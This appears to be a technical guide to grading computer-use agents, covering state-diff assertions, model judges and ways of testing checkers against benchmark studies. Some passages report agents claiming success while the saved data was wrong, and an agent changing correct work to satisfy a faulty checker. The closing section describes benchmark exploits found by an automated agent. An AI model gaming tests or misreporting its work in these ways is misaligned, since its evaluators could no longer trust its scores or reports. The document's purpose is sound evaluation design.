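### Can a model judge catch side effects?

A language model can read the whole run and decide whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have. Nobody has to list the forbidden changes in advance, and the method also works on systems where a tester can't take a snapshot of the starting state, such as WorkArena's ServiceNow instances.

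The Universal Verifier, the judge described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, has a separate step for side effects. It first writes scoring criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behavior can't influence them. These criteria can't cover every way a task might go wrong, so after scoring the run, the judge goes through it again to look for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as putting an extra item in the cart or signing up for a service. Such an action almost always makes the outcome a failure. It also lowers the separate score for how well the agent worked, by an amount that depends on its severity.

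On 140 runs labeled by in-house experts, this judge passed 1% of the runs marked as failures. On another 106 runs, labeled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of the failures. In both sets, it rejected almost a third of the runs marked as successes. These figures combine all kinds of failure, so they don't measure how well the side-effect step works.

The outside annotators sometimes missed failures that the judge caught. When they saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have deferred to a confident explanation in some cases, but one wrong click is easy to overlook in a long recording.

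*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges, tests this more directly. People recorded themselves doing office and design tasks, with a median of 121 steps. The tasks came in pairs with nearly identical instructions, and each instruction got its own recording. The benchmark then swaps the instructions within each pair, so that a competent recording no longer matches its request. In one case, the person in the recording publishes a changelog that the new instruction didn't ask for, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the 195-step run a success.

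Nothing in the recordings themselves looks like a mistake. When the researchers withheld the instructions, one model labeled 98.9% of the runs successful, whether or not they had been swapped. A judge therefore has to compare each run closely with the request.

The benchmark sorts failed runs into three types. In a critical mistake, the run doesn't achieve the main goal. In a misunderstanding, it gets a detail wrong without harming anything else. In a bad side effect, it achieves the goal but also does something that creates cost, risk or work for someone. For each type, the table gives the share of runs that a judge both rejected and classified correctly.

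| Judge | Critical mistake | Misunderstanding | Bad side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 72.9% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 87.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the ten judges on side effects, at 24.1% of 232 runs. A judge also scores zero on a run if it rejects the run but calls the problem a misunderstanding, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily miss the side effects in the other three quarters.

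The other published figures give a rough minimum for how many side-effect runs each judge rejected. On the harder part of the benchmark, which contains 107 side-effect runs, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the 301 failed runs and passed about 30. Even if all 30 were side-effect runs, it rejected at least 77 of the 107, or 72%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.7, which passed about 74 failed runs, gives a minimum of only 31%. So the best judge noticed that something was wrong in most of the side-effect runs but usually described it as another kind of error. That is good enough for a pass-or-fail verdict, but less useful to a developer who wants to know whether an agent harms things outside its task.

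The stricter judge also rejected more good work. On the harder part, GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the correct runs, and each verdict cost about 40 cents. Newer models may reject fewer correct runs and cost less. The benchmark's side effects are deliberate actions by a person following another instruction, so an agent's accidental second click may be easier or harder to spot. Lù and colleagues warn that their runs don't represent the full range of agent failures.

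A judge that works only from screenshots and action logs can't detect changes that appear in neither, and a better model won't fix this. The judge might notice the cancelled kettle order, because the agent probably had to open that order or tick its box. But if the network delivers the lamp cancellation twice and the shop issues a second refund, the recording still shows one click and one confirmation message. That refund appears only in the shop's refunds table, so the judge can catch it only if it can also read that table.

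## How do you write state assertions that capture the intended outcome?

A checker that reads the shop's refunds table will notice a second refund for the desk lamp only if the task's author told it to count the rows. An assertion is a condition of this kind, a statement about the saved data that the checker finds true or false. Most of the work of writing assertions comes before any code, when the author works out which rows a correct run leaves behind. For the lamp order, the steps are:

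1. Write the intended outcome as records. The easiest way is to cancel the order by hand through the customer's page on a fresh clone and read the state diff, which shows the restocked lamp and the refund as well as the order. The author still has to compare the diff with the shop's rules, because a bug in the clone would appear in it too.
2. List the required changes with exact counts: one order cancelled, one lamp back in stock, one refund.
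3. List what must stay unchanged. For a small shop, this can be "everything else".
4. Exclude volatile fields. Resetting the clone, cancelling the order again and comparing the two diffs will reveal most of them.
5. Allow every valid alternative, such as the optional note on the cancellation form.
6. Read the saved data through a channel that the agent can't alter.
7. Decide whether a run that does part of the job earns part of the credit.

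### The complete lamp check

The check below uses two copies of the database and the state diff between them. It is pseudo-SQL, simplified for reading.

```
-- before:  copy of every table at the start of the run
-- after:   copy of every table once the run and the shop's background jobs have ended
-- changes: the state diff, one line per added row, removed row or edited field
--          (col is '*' when the line is about a whole row)

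-- STATUS: the order is cancelled
ASSERT 'cancelled' = (SELECT status FROM after.orders WHERE id = 102)

-- STOCK: one lamp went back into stock
ASSERT (SELECT stock FROM after.products  WHERE id = 'lamp')
     = (SELECT stock FROM before.products WHERE id = 'lamp') + 1

-- REFUND: there is one new refund in all, and it is the right one
ASSERT 1 = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM changes
            WHERE tbl = 'refunds' AND kind = 'added')
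ASSERT 1 = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM after.refunds
            WHERE order_id = 102
              AND amount = (SELECT price_paid FROM before.orders WHERE id = 102))

-- REST: nothing else changed
ASSERT 0 = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM changes
            WHERE NOT (tbl = 'orders'   AND row = 102
                       AND col IN ('status', 'note', 'updated_at'))
              AND NOT (tbl = 'products' AND row = 'lamp'
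                       AND col IN ('stock', 'updated_at'))
              AND NOT (tbl = 'refunds'  AND kind = 'added'))
```

A run passes only if every assertion is true.

| Run | STATUS | STOCK | REFUND | REST | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cancellation | true | true | true | true | pass |
| Staff page | true | false (still 7) | false (no refund) | true | fail |
| Also cancels the kettle order | true | true | false (two new refunds) | false | fail |
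| Cancels twice, two refunds | true | false (now 9) | false (two new refunds) | true | fail |
| Correct, with an optional note | true | true | true | true | pass |

The REFUND assertions alone would reject all three faulty runs, but the other assertions catch faults that REFUND would miss. If an agent cancels the order correctly but also edits the customer's delivery address, only REST fails. If an agent with staff rights sets the status and adds the refund by hand but forgets the stock, only STOCK fails. STATUS fails if an agent adds the refund and corrects the stock but leaves the order pending, so that the customer is refunded and still receives the lamp.

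The run with the note passes because REST exempts the `note` field of order 102. Exempting the whole orders table would go too far, because REST would then not check the kettle order's new status. The `note` exemption accepts any text, including an invented reason. An author can prevent this by requiring the note to be empty or to match one of the reasons the customer gave.

REFUND counts rows because comparing lists can hide a duplicate. SQL's `EXCEPT` returns the rows that one table has and another lacks, but it drops repeats. Once the check omits the volatile refund id and timestamp, two refunds of 40 euros for order 102 look identical, and `EXCEPT` returns only one. AppWorld's dinner tests missed duplicate payment requests in a similar way, and a count fixed that too.

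### Where the expected values come from

The check reads the refund amount from the starting copy of the order instead of hardcoding 40. A hardcoded value becomes wrong when the clone's data change or the same template produces a task about another product. When Bechard and colleagues adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks, they replaced fixed values with queries to the running application.

*AgentProofBench* shows that a check with a hard-coded value can give the wrong grade when the starting data changes. Two DeepSeek models wrote check programs for 48 tasks on services such as Slack and Linear, a project tracker. The researchers then changed the starting data so that the same instruction called for a different result. One task asks the agent to assign a record called Plot B3 to Rashida and keep its initial status, which was Active in the original data and Dormant in the changed data.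 One program had "Active" hard-coded, so it rejected an agent that correctly kept Dormant and accepted one that switched the record to Active.

Most of the programs still graded correctly after the data changed. Two models wrote 96 programs each, and 89 from one and 83 from the other graded every test outcome correctly on the original data. After the change, six of the 89 and three of the 83 made an error. But the researchers had told the models to take such values from the starting state, so programs written without that instruction may do worse.

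Business rules can supply expected values too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a program that compares an agent's changes with an approved outcome. The application records that outcome before the agent acts, based on the request, the starting data and its own rules. If the request is to cancel the unshipped items in an order, the rules determine which items to cancel from their starting status and how much to refund.

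In the paper's main example, the application approves one change, marking pending invoice 4711 as paid. When the agent does this, a trigger (a rule that the database runs automatically) also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The list of actual changes no longer matches the list of approved ones, so EffectMatch undoes both changes before the database makes them permanent. The lists keep repeats, so a change made twice doesn't match a single approval.

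Zhang and colleagues don't let the agent write the approved outcome, because an agent that misread the request could approve its own mistake. In a test on 12 business tasks, they wrote the approved outcomes by hand. EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. The researchers planted only faults they had thought of, so the test doesn't show how many other kinds exist.

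### Matching each required change

Many tasks require several changes of the same kind, and counting those changes is too weak a check on its own. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites. Each task runs once on the normal site and once with an added obstacle, such as a decoy record or a failed request. Every check lists the required entries and the invariants, which are parts of the data that the agent must not modify.

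One task asks the agent to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. Suppose the agent marks four of them and a newsletter. Five emails have changed from unread to read, so a check that only counts changes would pass the run. The BreakingWeb checker instead tries to match each required email to a different change. It finds only four matches, so the run fails. Marking the newsletter as read also breaks an invariant. The agent can mark the emails in any order.

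Yin and colleagues print one check in full, for the task of adding the cheapest electronics product, a USB cable, to the shopping cart. The check requires a new cart row with that product's id, its name and a quantity of 1. The price, chosen options and time added may have any value. Under the invariants, the rest of the cart and the products, addresses, payment methods, orders and returns must stay unchanged.

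Even this careful check appears to have a gap that could let a run pass with two cables in the cart. A single required entry needs only one matching row, and the cart invariant doesn't cover rows for the cable, so the check would miss a repeated addition if the site saved it as a second row. It would reject the run if the site instead raised the quantity to 2. The lamp check's first REFUND assertion closes this kind of gap by counting all new refunds, not just those that match.

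### What must stay unchanged

Designs differ most in how they treat changes that nobody listed. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a benchmark from the automation company Zapier that simulates 47 business applications, lists forbidden changes one by one. These negative assertions are meant to stop an agent from, for example, emailing everyone in the company to be sure of including the right person.

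In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to look up which one takes priority, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the other, and post a summary in a Slack channel. Five assertions check for required changes and six check for forbidden ones, such as renaming one of three similar Zoom meetings or posting in the general channel. The forbidden changes cover the mistakes that the task makes likely. But the calendar also holds a daily team meeting that no assertion checks, so an agent that also deleted that meeting would still pass.

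BreakingWeb's invariants protect whole collections of records, so a task author doesn't have to guess which order an agent might damage, but still has to remember to include the orders collection.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark of 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its checker copies the tables before and after a run and computes the diff. Each assertion specifies a kind of change (added, removed or updated), a table, conditions on the fields and an expected count. A run fails if it makes any change that no assertion explains, unless the change affects only fields on an ignore list, such as `updated_at`. REST follows the same rule.

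In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues criticize τ-bench for checking only the target state and so missing unrelated changes. This seems mistaken, because τ-bench compares the whole final database with the goal database, and an unrelated change would make the two differ. Agent-Diff adds a way to state the outcome without replaying a reference solution, and it allows looser conditions on individual fields.

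A rule about unlisted changes covers only what the clone saves. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications and other internal effects out of their replicas, reasoning that the agent can't see them and that they don't matter for evaluation. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat an unapproved notification as a fault. Whether a notification matters for grading an agent depends on who receives it. If the lamp shop emails the customer about a cancellation, the clone should save outgoing emails in a table and the check should require exactly one. Two emails would then reveal a repeated request, even if the refunds were right.

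### Whole-state comparison or hand-written assertions?

Comparing the whole state catches changes the author didn't anticipate, but it also rejects harmless ones the author forgot to allow. Hand-written assertions allow any change, harmful or not, to parts of the state they don't check.

Yin and colleagues' results suggest how much the second weakness can matter. Six of their agents read web pages as text. In about 330 of those agents' 3,114 runs with an added obstacle, the agent made every required change but also broke an invariant. The six agents' average pass rate was 33%, and it would have been about 43% without the invariants. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because many of the obstacles were decoys that could lead an agent to change the wrong record. Some of the invariants may also have been too strict.

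Abrich proposes using a single whole-state comparison for every task instead of writing separate assertions for each template, but has not measured how often it would reject correct work.

If the tester can copy and reset the clone, the best default is probably to write assertions for the required changes, where some variation is legitimate, and apply a whole-state rule to everything else, as in the lamp check and Agent-Diff. Exemptions from that rule should be as narrow as possible, ideally one field of one row.

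Starting with strict assertions makes sense partly because their mistakes are easier to find. If an assertion's author forgets to allow a harmless change, correct runs fail, and anyone who reads those runs will see the mistake. A missing invariant lets incorrect runs pass, and few people inspect passes. This argument is weaker if nobody reads the failures or if the application writes a lot of data in the background. On ServiceNow's remote instances, where a full comparison isn't possible, the author can at least write invariants for the tables an agent is most likely to damage.

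### Runs that fail can also do damage

A pass-or-fail verdict gives all failed runs the same grade, even when some do more harm than others. An agent that gives up without touching the lamp order leaves the customer no worse off. An agent that uses the staff page cancels the order without refunding the customer, and an employee has to fix it.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) has 28 tasks that run on Windows software, including programs for dental practices, clinics and accounting. Each task specifies a starting state, a goal, and the changes that are allowed and forbidden. The checker takes a snapshot before and after every run, including runs that time out, and grades each run using both the state of the data and the agent's own report. The table gives the results for three of the six agents, with instructions written by experts.

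| Agent | Reports success, data correct | Reports success, data wrong | Fails, data acceptable | Fails, data damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 never damaged anything, but it completed only one task. Kimi K2.5 completed 12 and left something wrong in 10. Each agent attempted each task once, so small differences mean little. The "wrong" column also includes runs that returned an incorrect value without damaging a record.

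In one run, an agent added a new patient to a dental program, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the saved row had 4212505 as the insurance number instead of 1234567890. A clinic might not notice the error until it sent a bill.

A checker that already computes a state diff needs almost no extra work to separate failed runs that changed nothing from those that changed something. For the lamp order, it only has to record whether `changes` is empty when a run fails.

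### Reading the evidence where the agent can't write

Some of BreakingWeb's obstacles make the site confirm a save that never reached the server, for example with a forged "Saved" message. The checker reads the server's data, so the run fails unless the agent notices and saves again. The six text-reading agents met false confirmations in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. *LiveUIBench* (2026) also treats an on-screen acknowledgment as evidence only that the interface responded, and uses separate reads to check the saved record.

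The checker in *UI-CUBE* (2025) reads the application's state from `window.app_state`, an object in the web page, which avoids failures caused by harmless changes in the page's appearance. But a script running in the page could in principle edit that object, so the design is safest for agents that can't run scripts.

In BreakingWeb, the agent and the web pages use one set of addresses, while the test harness uses another, protected by a secret key, to reset the site and fetch the diff. In the lamp shop, the checker could use a read-only database login that the agent never sees. The starting copy must also be out of the agent's reach, because editing `before` would change the verdict just as editing `after` would. The evidence has to last until the checker reads it, and WorkArena's page flag did not always last that long.

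A checker sometimes can't get all the evidence it needs. EffectMatch returns a third verdict, indeterminate, when it can't establish that it has captured every change. A benchmark's checker needs a similar verdict. If the refunds table doesn't respond, the checker should report an error rather than a fail, so that the tester can repeat the run and the agent isn't marked down for a broken test.

### Several right answers

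Acceptable outcomes can differ in a single value. BreakingWeb assertions can require an exact value, one value from a list, a number within a range, or text that contains certain words. AutomationBench uses exact text matches, which are predictable but can be harsh. One of its tasks asks the agent to create an entry for a fire drill and notify a Slack channel, and the check requires the message to contain "Due: 2026-02-18". An agent that wrote "due February 18" would fail, which is fair only if the task's instructions, or the emails and policies the agent has to read, specify that format.

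When a task calls for judgment, Shepard and Salimans require the agent to record its decision in a structured field, such as a priority or a status. The checker can compare a field much more reliably than a paragraph explaining the decision.

Other tasks have two or more complete outcomes. Suppose the customer accepts either a card refund or store credit for the lamp. An author might replace the REFUND assertions with "a refund exists or the credit balance went up by 40". That would pass an agent that did both and gave the customer 80 euros. The alternatives have to be whole outcomes:

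```
ASSERT (one new refund of 40 for order 102 AND credit balance unchanged)
    OR (no new refunds AND credit balance up by 40)
```

REST must then also exempt the customer's credit balance, which is safe because the new assertion checks its value in both cases. If a task has more than a few such outcomes, it is usually better to make the instruction more specific.

### When the right outcome is no change

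If the customer asks the agent to cancel order 101, which has already shipped, the agent should explain that it can't and leave the shop alone. The state assertion is simple:

```
ASSERT 0 = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM changes)
```

When the correct outcome is no change, an agent that crashes on the first page also passes the state check. Abrich cites an audit by Zhu and colleagues which found that τ-bench scored empty responses as successes on some tasks. The check therefore also needs evidence from the agent's answer. A structured status, such as the error codes in WebArena-Verified, can show that the agent identified the right reason for leaving the state unchanged. AutomationBench avoids the problem by requiring every task to change something, which simplifies grading but leaves out requests that an agent should refuse.

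Tasks that only ask for information need an assertion that the application's state is unchanged, plus a check of the answer. The checker should take the expected answer from the starting copy of the application. In the GitLab task about the RSS token, an agent that replaced the token and reported the new one would then fail both checks.

### Partial credit

If each of the lamp check's four parts earned equal credit, an agent that did nothing would score 25%, because REST is true when nothing changes. The staff-page run would score 50%, even though the customer has neither the lamp nor the money.

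BreakingWeb avoids the first problem by using invariants only to subtract from the score. The score is the weighted share of required entries that the agent completed, minus a penalty for each broken invariant, with a minimum of zero. Marking four of the five invoice emails earns most of the credit but still fails the task, because a pass requires the full score and no penalty. Agent-Diff is stricter about damage and gives no credit to a run that contains an unlisted change.

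Partial credit can change how agents rank. On Agent-Diff, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 with partial credit and Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8, which is effectively a tie. Counting only tasks completed in full, Gemini passed 67% and Grok 52%. The full-completion rates probably matter more to someone choosing an agent to run unattended.

AutomationBench originally gave no partial credit, because businesses don't want half-finished workflows. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, uses a later version of the benchmark that removes any credit a model could earn by doing nothing. It reports the strict pass rate as the main result and the average partial credit beside it, because the strict rate hides most of the differences between successive versions of a model. This is a sensible use of partial credit, since it helps developers see progress while the pass rate still measures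 how often the job gets done.

### Rules that the end state can't show

If the lamp shop requires its agents to ask for confirmation before cancelling an order, as τ-bench's shop does for returns, the tester has to check that the customer clearly agreed before the agent's first cancel request. This check requires the conversation and the times of the agent's requests. Searching for the word "yes" would miss "go ahead", so the tester may need a language model as judge, or a confirmation button whose clicks the shop records.

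Reading private data is harder to detect from the end state, because looking at a record normally changes nothing. If the agent opens another customer's order while searching for the lamp, only a network trace or the server's access log will show it. An assertion over the log could require that the agent received no other customer's order pages. This wouldn't show whether the agent used what it read, but many privacy rules forbid the access itself. BreakingWeb's sites keep audit logs, but Yin and colleagues use them only for debugging and analyzing failures, so reading the wrong record doesn't affect a score.

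The state diff can also miss a mistake that the agent undoes, as when it cancels the kettle order and then reinstates it. Developers can configure Zhang and colleagues' system to compare either net changes or a record of every write, and the record would show both steps.

Testers should report violations of such rules separately from whether the agent reached the intended outcome. If one score covers both, a developer can't tell whether an agent cancelled the wrong orders or cancelled the right ones without asking first, and the two failures need different fixes.

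## How can a checker be tested before its verdicts are trusted?

A checker is a program, so its author can test it on end states whose correct verdicts they already know. If the lamp checker fails a correct cancellation or passes a run that did nothing, the author can fix it before any agent's score depends on it.

The table lists six faults the lamp checker might have and a test that would reveal each one, roughly in order of effort.

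| Fault in the lamp checker | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| It looks for "canceled", but the shop saves "cancelled" | Replay the reference solution |
| It passes if any order is cancelled, and the test data already include one | Grade a run that does nothing |
| It passes if exactly one order changed to cancelled, whichever order that is | Grade a correct run of "Cancel my kettle order" |
| It tests that a refund exists but doesn't count the refunds | Add a second refund to a correct end state |
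| It relies on a starting copy that the agent can edit | Let an agent search for undeserved passes |
| It rejects a cancellation with an optional note | Have people regrade failed runs |

### Replaying the reference solution

The simplest test is to reset the clone, run the reference solution and see whether the checker passes it. If it fails, the task is impossible, the reference solution is out of date, or the checker is wrong.

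Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend this test in a checklist for benchmark developers. The checklist covers whether the tasks measure the intended skill, whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

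In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Regularly replaying the reference solutions would probably have revealed the problem. A clone doesn't change by itself, but an update to the application can break a checker in the same way.

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combine replay with other tests. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites. A formal model of each site determines what every click does. They validated each site at four levels:

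1. Unit tests run the model without a browser, for example to make sure that it rejects invalid actions.
2. Browser tests click and type on the real pages and compare the effect with the model.
3. A script replays every task's reference solution in a browser, and the final state has to satisfy the task's checker.
4. People read early agent runs, looking for checker mistakes and ambiguous test data.

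In the lamp shop, the unit tests could catch a cancel operation that omits the refund, and the browser tests could catch a Cancel button hidden behind a banner. The replay would catch the misspelled status, and the people might notice the optional note. But none of the four levels deliberately tests the checker on a wrong end state, so the replays would not expose a checker that passes every run.

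A published score can also be more lenient than the checker behind it. Some agents found the right item but never carried out the final action, and Chung and colleagues counted those runs as successes. Under this rule, an agent that opened order 102 and stopped there could pass with the order still pending.

### Runs that should fail

A checker should fail an agent that does nothing on every task, and testing this requires no language model. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent giving empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty-response agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. Similarly, WebArena's GPT-4 judge accepted an empty reply when the reference answer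 was "N/A".

Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that recites everything in the database. Because τ-bench searched the agent's messages for certain strings, this agent would pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks.

The empty run is a weak test of the lamp checker, because order 102 stays pending and almost any check of its status will fail the run. It shows only that the checker won't pass a run that changes nothing.

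A few trial runs with an ordinary agent cost more but can reveal other problems. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for surprising results, since an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and a hard task they keep passing may have a shortcut. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a benchmark of self-hosted web applications, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that an agent built on GPT-4o consistently passed a fairly complex security task because it had found a shortcut. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates on the affected tasks by up to 10%. They also tightened a loose state check on nine other tasks, which lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

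In the next test, the tester grades one task's correct run with another task's checker, which should reject it. Abrich did this with 2,263 mismatched runs on AppWorld and 426 on WorkArena, and none passed. In most of these pairs, the tasks are easy to tell apart, since a run that sends a text message is unlikely to satisfy a checker for payments. Pairs that differ in one detail, such as the lamp order and the kettle order, are more informative, and Abrich's checkers rejected all of those too.

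A checker can be right to pass another task's run in this test. "Cancel order 102" and "Cancel my pending lamp order" leave the same end state, so each checker should pass the other's run. Abrich therefore didn't count such passes as false positives without further evidence. The test also reveals little about the frame condition, because a run of another task usually leaves the requested work undone, and the checker can reject it for that reason alone.

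### Editing a correct end state

To test the frame condition, the tester needs a run that does the whole job and then does something wrong. Abrich edited the actions of a reference solution, but changing the saved data directly is quicker. In the lamp shop, the tester cancels order 102 properly, copies the database and edits the copies. One copy gets a second refund, another a cancelled kettle order, and a third a stock of 9. The checker should reject all three.

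Sun's August 2026 study tested checkers in this way on ToolSandbox, AppWorld and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The ten harmful edits that the checkers missed were all in ToolSandbox, probably because they were on neither its list of milestones nor its list of forbidden events.

Overall, the checkers rejected 91% of the edits in Sun's sample, but they may catch a different share of the mistakes agents make themselves.

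Direct edits can create a state that the application would never save. If the shop's database adds a refund whenever an order is cancelled, a cancelled order without a refund can't occur, so it doesn't matter if the checker would pass one. Direct edits also produce no network requests, so they can't test a checker that reads network traces.

The edited copies and their correct verdicts form a test suite for the checker. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing checkers, finds gaps in such a suite by breaking the checker, for example by removing a condition or making it always true, and then using it to grade the saved outcomes. If no verdict changes, the suite can't detect the broken condition.

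If someone deletes the STOCK assertion from the lamp check, no verdict will change unless the suite includes an outcome that only STOCK rejects, such as an order that was cancelled and refunded without the lamp being restocked.

In VerifierBench, the test suites for the 222 tasks detected all 1,410 broken checkers. The tasks include 32 from τ²-bench and 28 from AppWorld. The benchmark excluded 45 other tasks, so the perfect result may partly reflect which tasks were kept. The method also can't reveal a condition the author never wrote, because there is nothing to remove.

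### Changing the starting data

A checker that works on one set of data may fail on another, as some of the DeepSeek models' programs in *AgentProofBench* did when they hard-coded values. The benchmark has 97 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and 48 of them test for this problem. Each of those 48 has an additional starting state that differs only in irrelevant ways. Every starting state comes with a correct outcome and two faulty ones, and 42 tasks also have a second correct outcome that the instruction allows.

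Flash and Pro each wrote 96 programs, and the irrelevant changes didn't affect the programs' verdicts. When the new data called for a different result, the programs accepted about 89% of the correct outcomes and 2% to 4% of the faulty ones, so most of their mistakes were rejections of correct work.

In a harder test, the researchers took choices that had been correct for the original data and applied them to the changed data, where they were wrong. Flash's programs accepted 6 of 96 such outcomes, and Pro's accepted 5. One of Pro's programs had graded all 12 ordinary outcomes of its task correctly but accepted a run that left out a file the new data made relevant.

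On the changed data, 82 of Flash's old programs and 79 of Pro's made no mistakes in any test. When the models wrote new programs for that data, 82 of Flash's and 86 of Pro's made none. By this measure, reusing old programs worked as well as writing new ones for Flash and slightly worse for Pro.

A model that judges each run afresh rejects fewer correct outcomes than a checking program does, but it accepts more faulty ones. On 36 tasks, checking programs written by Flash accepted 78% of the correct outcomes and 3.5% of the faulty ones. When Flash judged the runs itself, it accepted 99% of the correct outcomes and 32% of the faulty ones.

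The researchers also tested whether a program's mistakes mattered in use. They let programs decide whether an agent's work was finished or needed another attempt, and started each agent from two saved points in its run. The agent delivered a correct result from both points in 32 of 33 cases when the program had passed the ordinary tests on the changed data, but in 1 of 11 cases when the program had made a mistake on those tests.

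In one failure, the agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the work. The agent was told only that its work wasn't accepted, so it moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result. Agents did better with no program, when a message asked them to finish the request and preserve completed work. From the midpoint of their runs, Flash agents given this message delivered 20 of 22 correct results, compared with 17 under a program, and Pro agents delivered 22, compared with 16.

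### Testing the clone itself

All of these tests assume that the clone works properly, but its bugs can end up in the checker's expected values.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested for such bugs by turning each operation's documentation into small tests of the conditions it states and the changes it describes. A program then called the operation in a fresh environment, compared the data before and after, and reported any mismatch with the documentation. For one benchmark, they compared the code with the documentation by hand.

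An audit of 34 data-changing operations in four benchmarks confirmed seven defects. Agents in these benchmarks call functions instead of using web pages, but the server behind a cloned website could have the same defects.

Two of the defects are in τ²-bench. Its airline cancels reservations without releasing the seats, and a comment in the code reads "Seats release not implemented!!!" Its telephone company has an operation that adds mobile data to a customer's line, which the documentation says must be active. Someone had disabled that test in the code, so the operation also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer.

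Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed five reference solutions for each of the two defects, and none of the ten triggered the fault. To trigger the telephone fault, they then took the reference solutions of all 1,120 tasks that use the operation, suspended the line just before adding the data, and reactivated it afterwards. The official checker passed all 1,120 runs. After a repair, the operation refused to add data to the suspended line, and the checker failed all 1,120 runs.

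This shows that the checker can reward an agent for breaking a documented rule, but not how often an agent would break one. The total is large only because the researchers built one such run for each task.

The airline fault didn't change any verdicts. τ²-bench grades airline tasks by comparing the agent's entire final database with a goal database built using the same faulty operation, so both contain the error.

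The audit also covered MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records. Its environment returns a success message for each write request but saves nothing. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The checker uses the success message as evidence, so a pass on a write task shows only that the request had the right contents.

The audit program missed 33 of the 51 faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted in real operations. It detected 11 and couldn't grade the other seven. It also flagged two of five harmless cases. People had already found most of the confirmed problems by reading the source code, so a tester with limited time should probably start with the code.

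A clone can also produce different data when the same actions are repeated, which makes replay tests harder to interpret. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of AppWorld runs by GPT-4o. They replayed each run twice with the random-number generator set once at the start and twice with it reset before every step, for 284 attempts in total.

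A replay was accepted if its printed output, saved changes and verdict matched the record. Of the 71 runs, 42 were accepted with the single setting and 68 with the repeated resets. Most of the difference came from expiry times in printed messages. Comparing only saved changes and verdicts raised the counts to 66 and 70.

The four runs that account for the remaining gap had the same verdict in both versions but different rows in the phone app's tables. This wasn't a checker error, because the task didn't depend on those rows. But a tester who compares whole databases would have to exclude the affected fields as volatile.

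Two replays that leave matching database rows can still behave differently later. In one case, two replays matched on every test, but the same request for a password reset code then left different rows because their random-number generators were at different points. In another experiment, the clone kept its list of cancelled logins in memory instead of the database, and the same login worked in one replay but failed in the other. This matters if a tester restores a saved database and continues from there.

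Running the checker can alter the evidence. In ten cases, AppWorld's checker changed which copy of the data a later export read, so the exported changes no longer matched the record. A tester can avoid this by saving the end state before grading it.

### Searching for undeserved passes

The tests so far cover mistakes that someone thought to plant. Another approach is to give an agent the benchmark's code and ask it to find ways to score without doing the tasks.

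Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this search with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of them, the exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. WebArena's main flaws were weak text matching and reference answers that an agent could reach during a run. Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach would fix the second flaw, and Zhu and colleagues' checklist already includes that step.

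Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the flaws. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but a new search often found others. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These were better designed from the start, with features such as strong separation between the agent and the grader, and fixed scoring rules. When attack and repair continued on these four, the share fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds.

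A zero means that the search found no remaining way to score without doing the tasks, given this coding agent and this amount of effort. This is useful evidence because the same search had found many ways before the repairs, but it doesn't prove that none remain. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles, and a more capable agent might find new ones.

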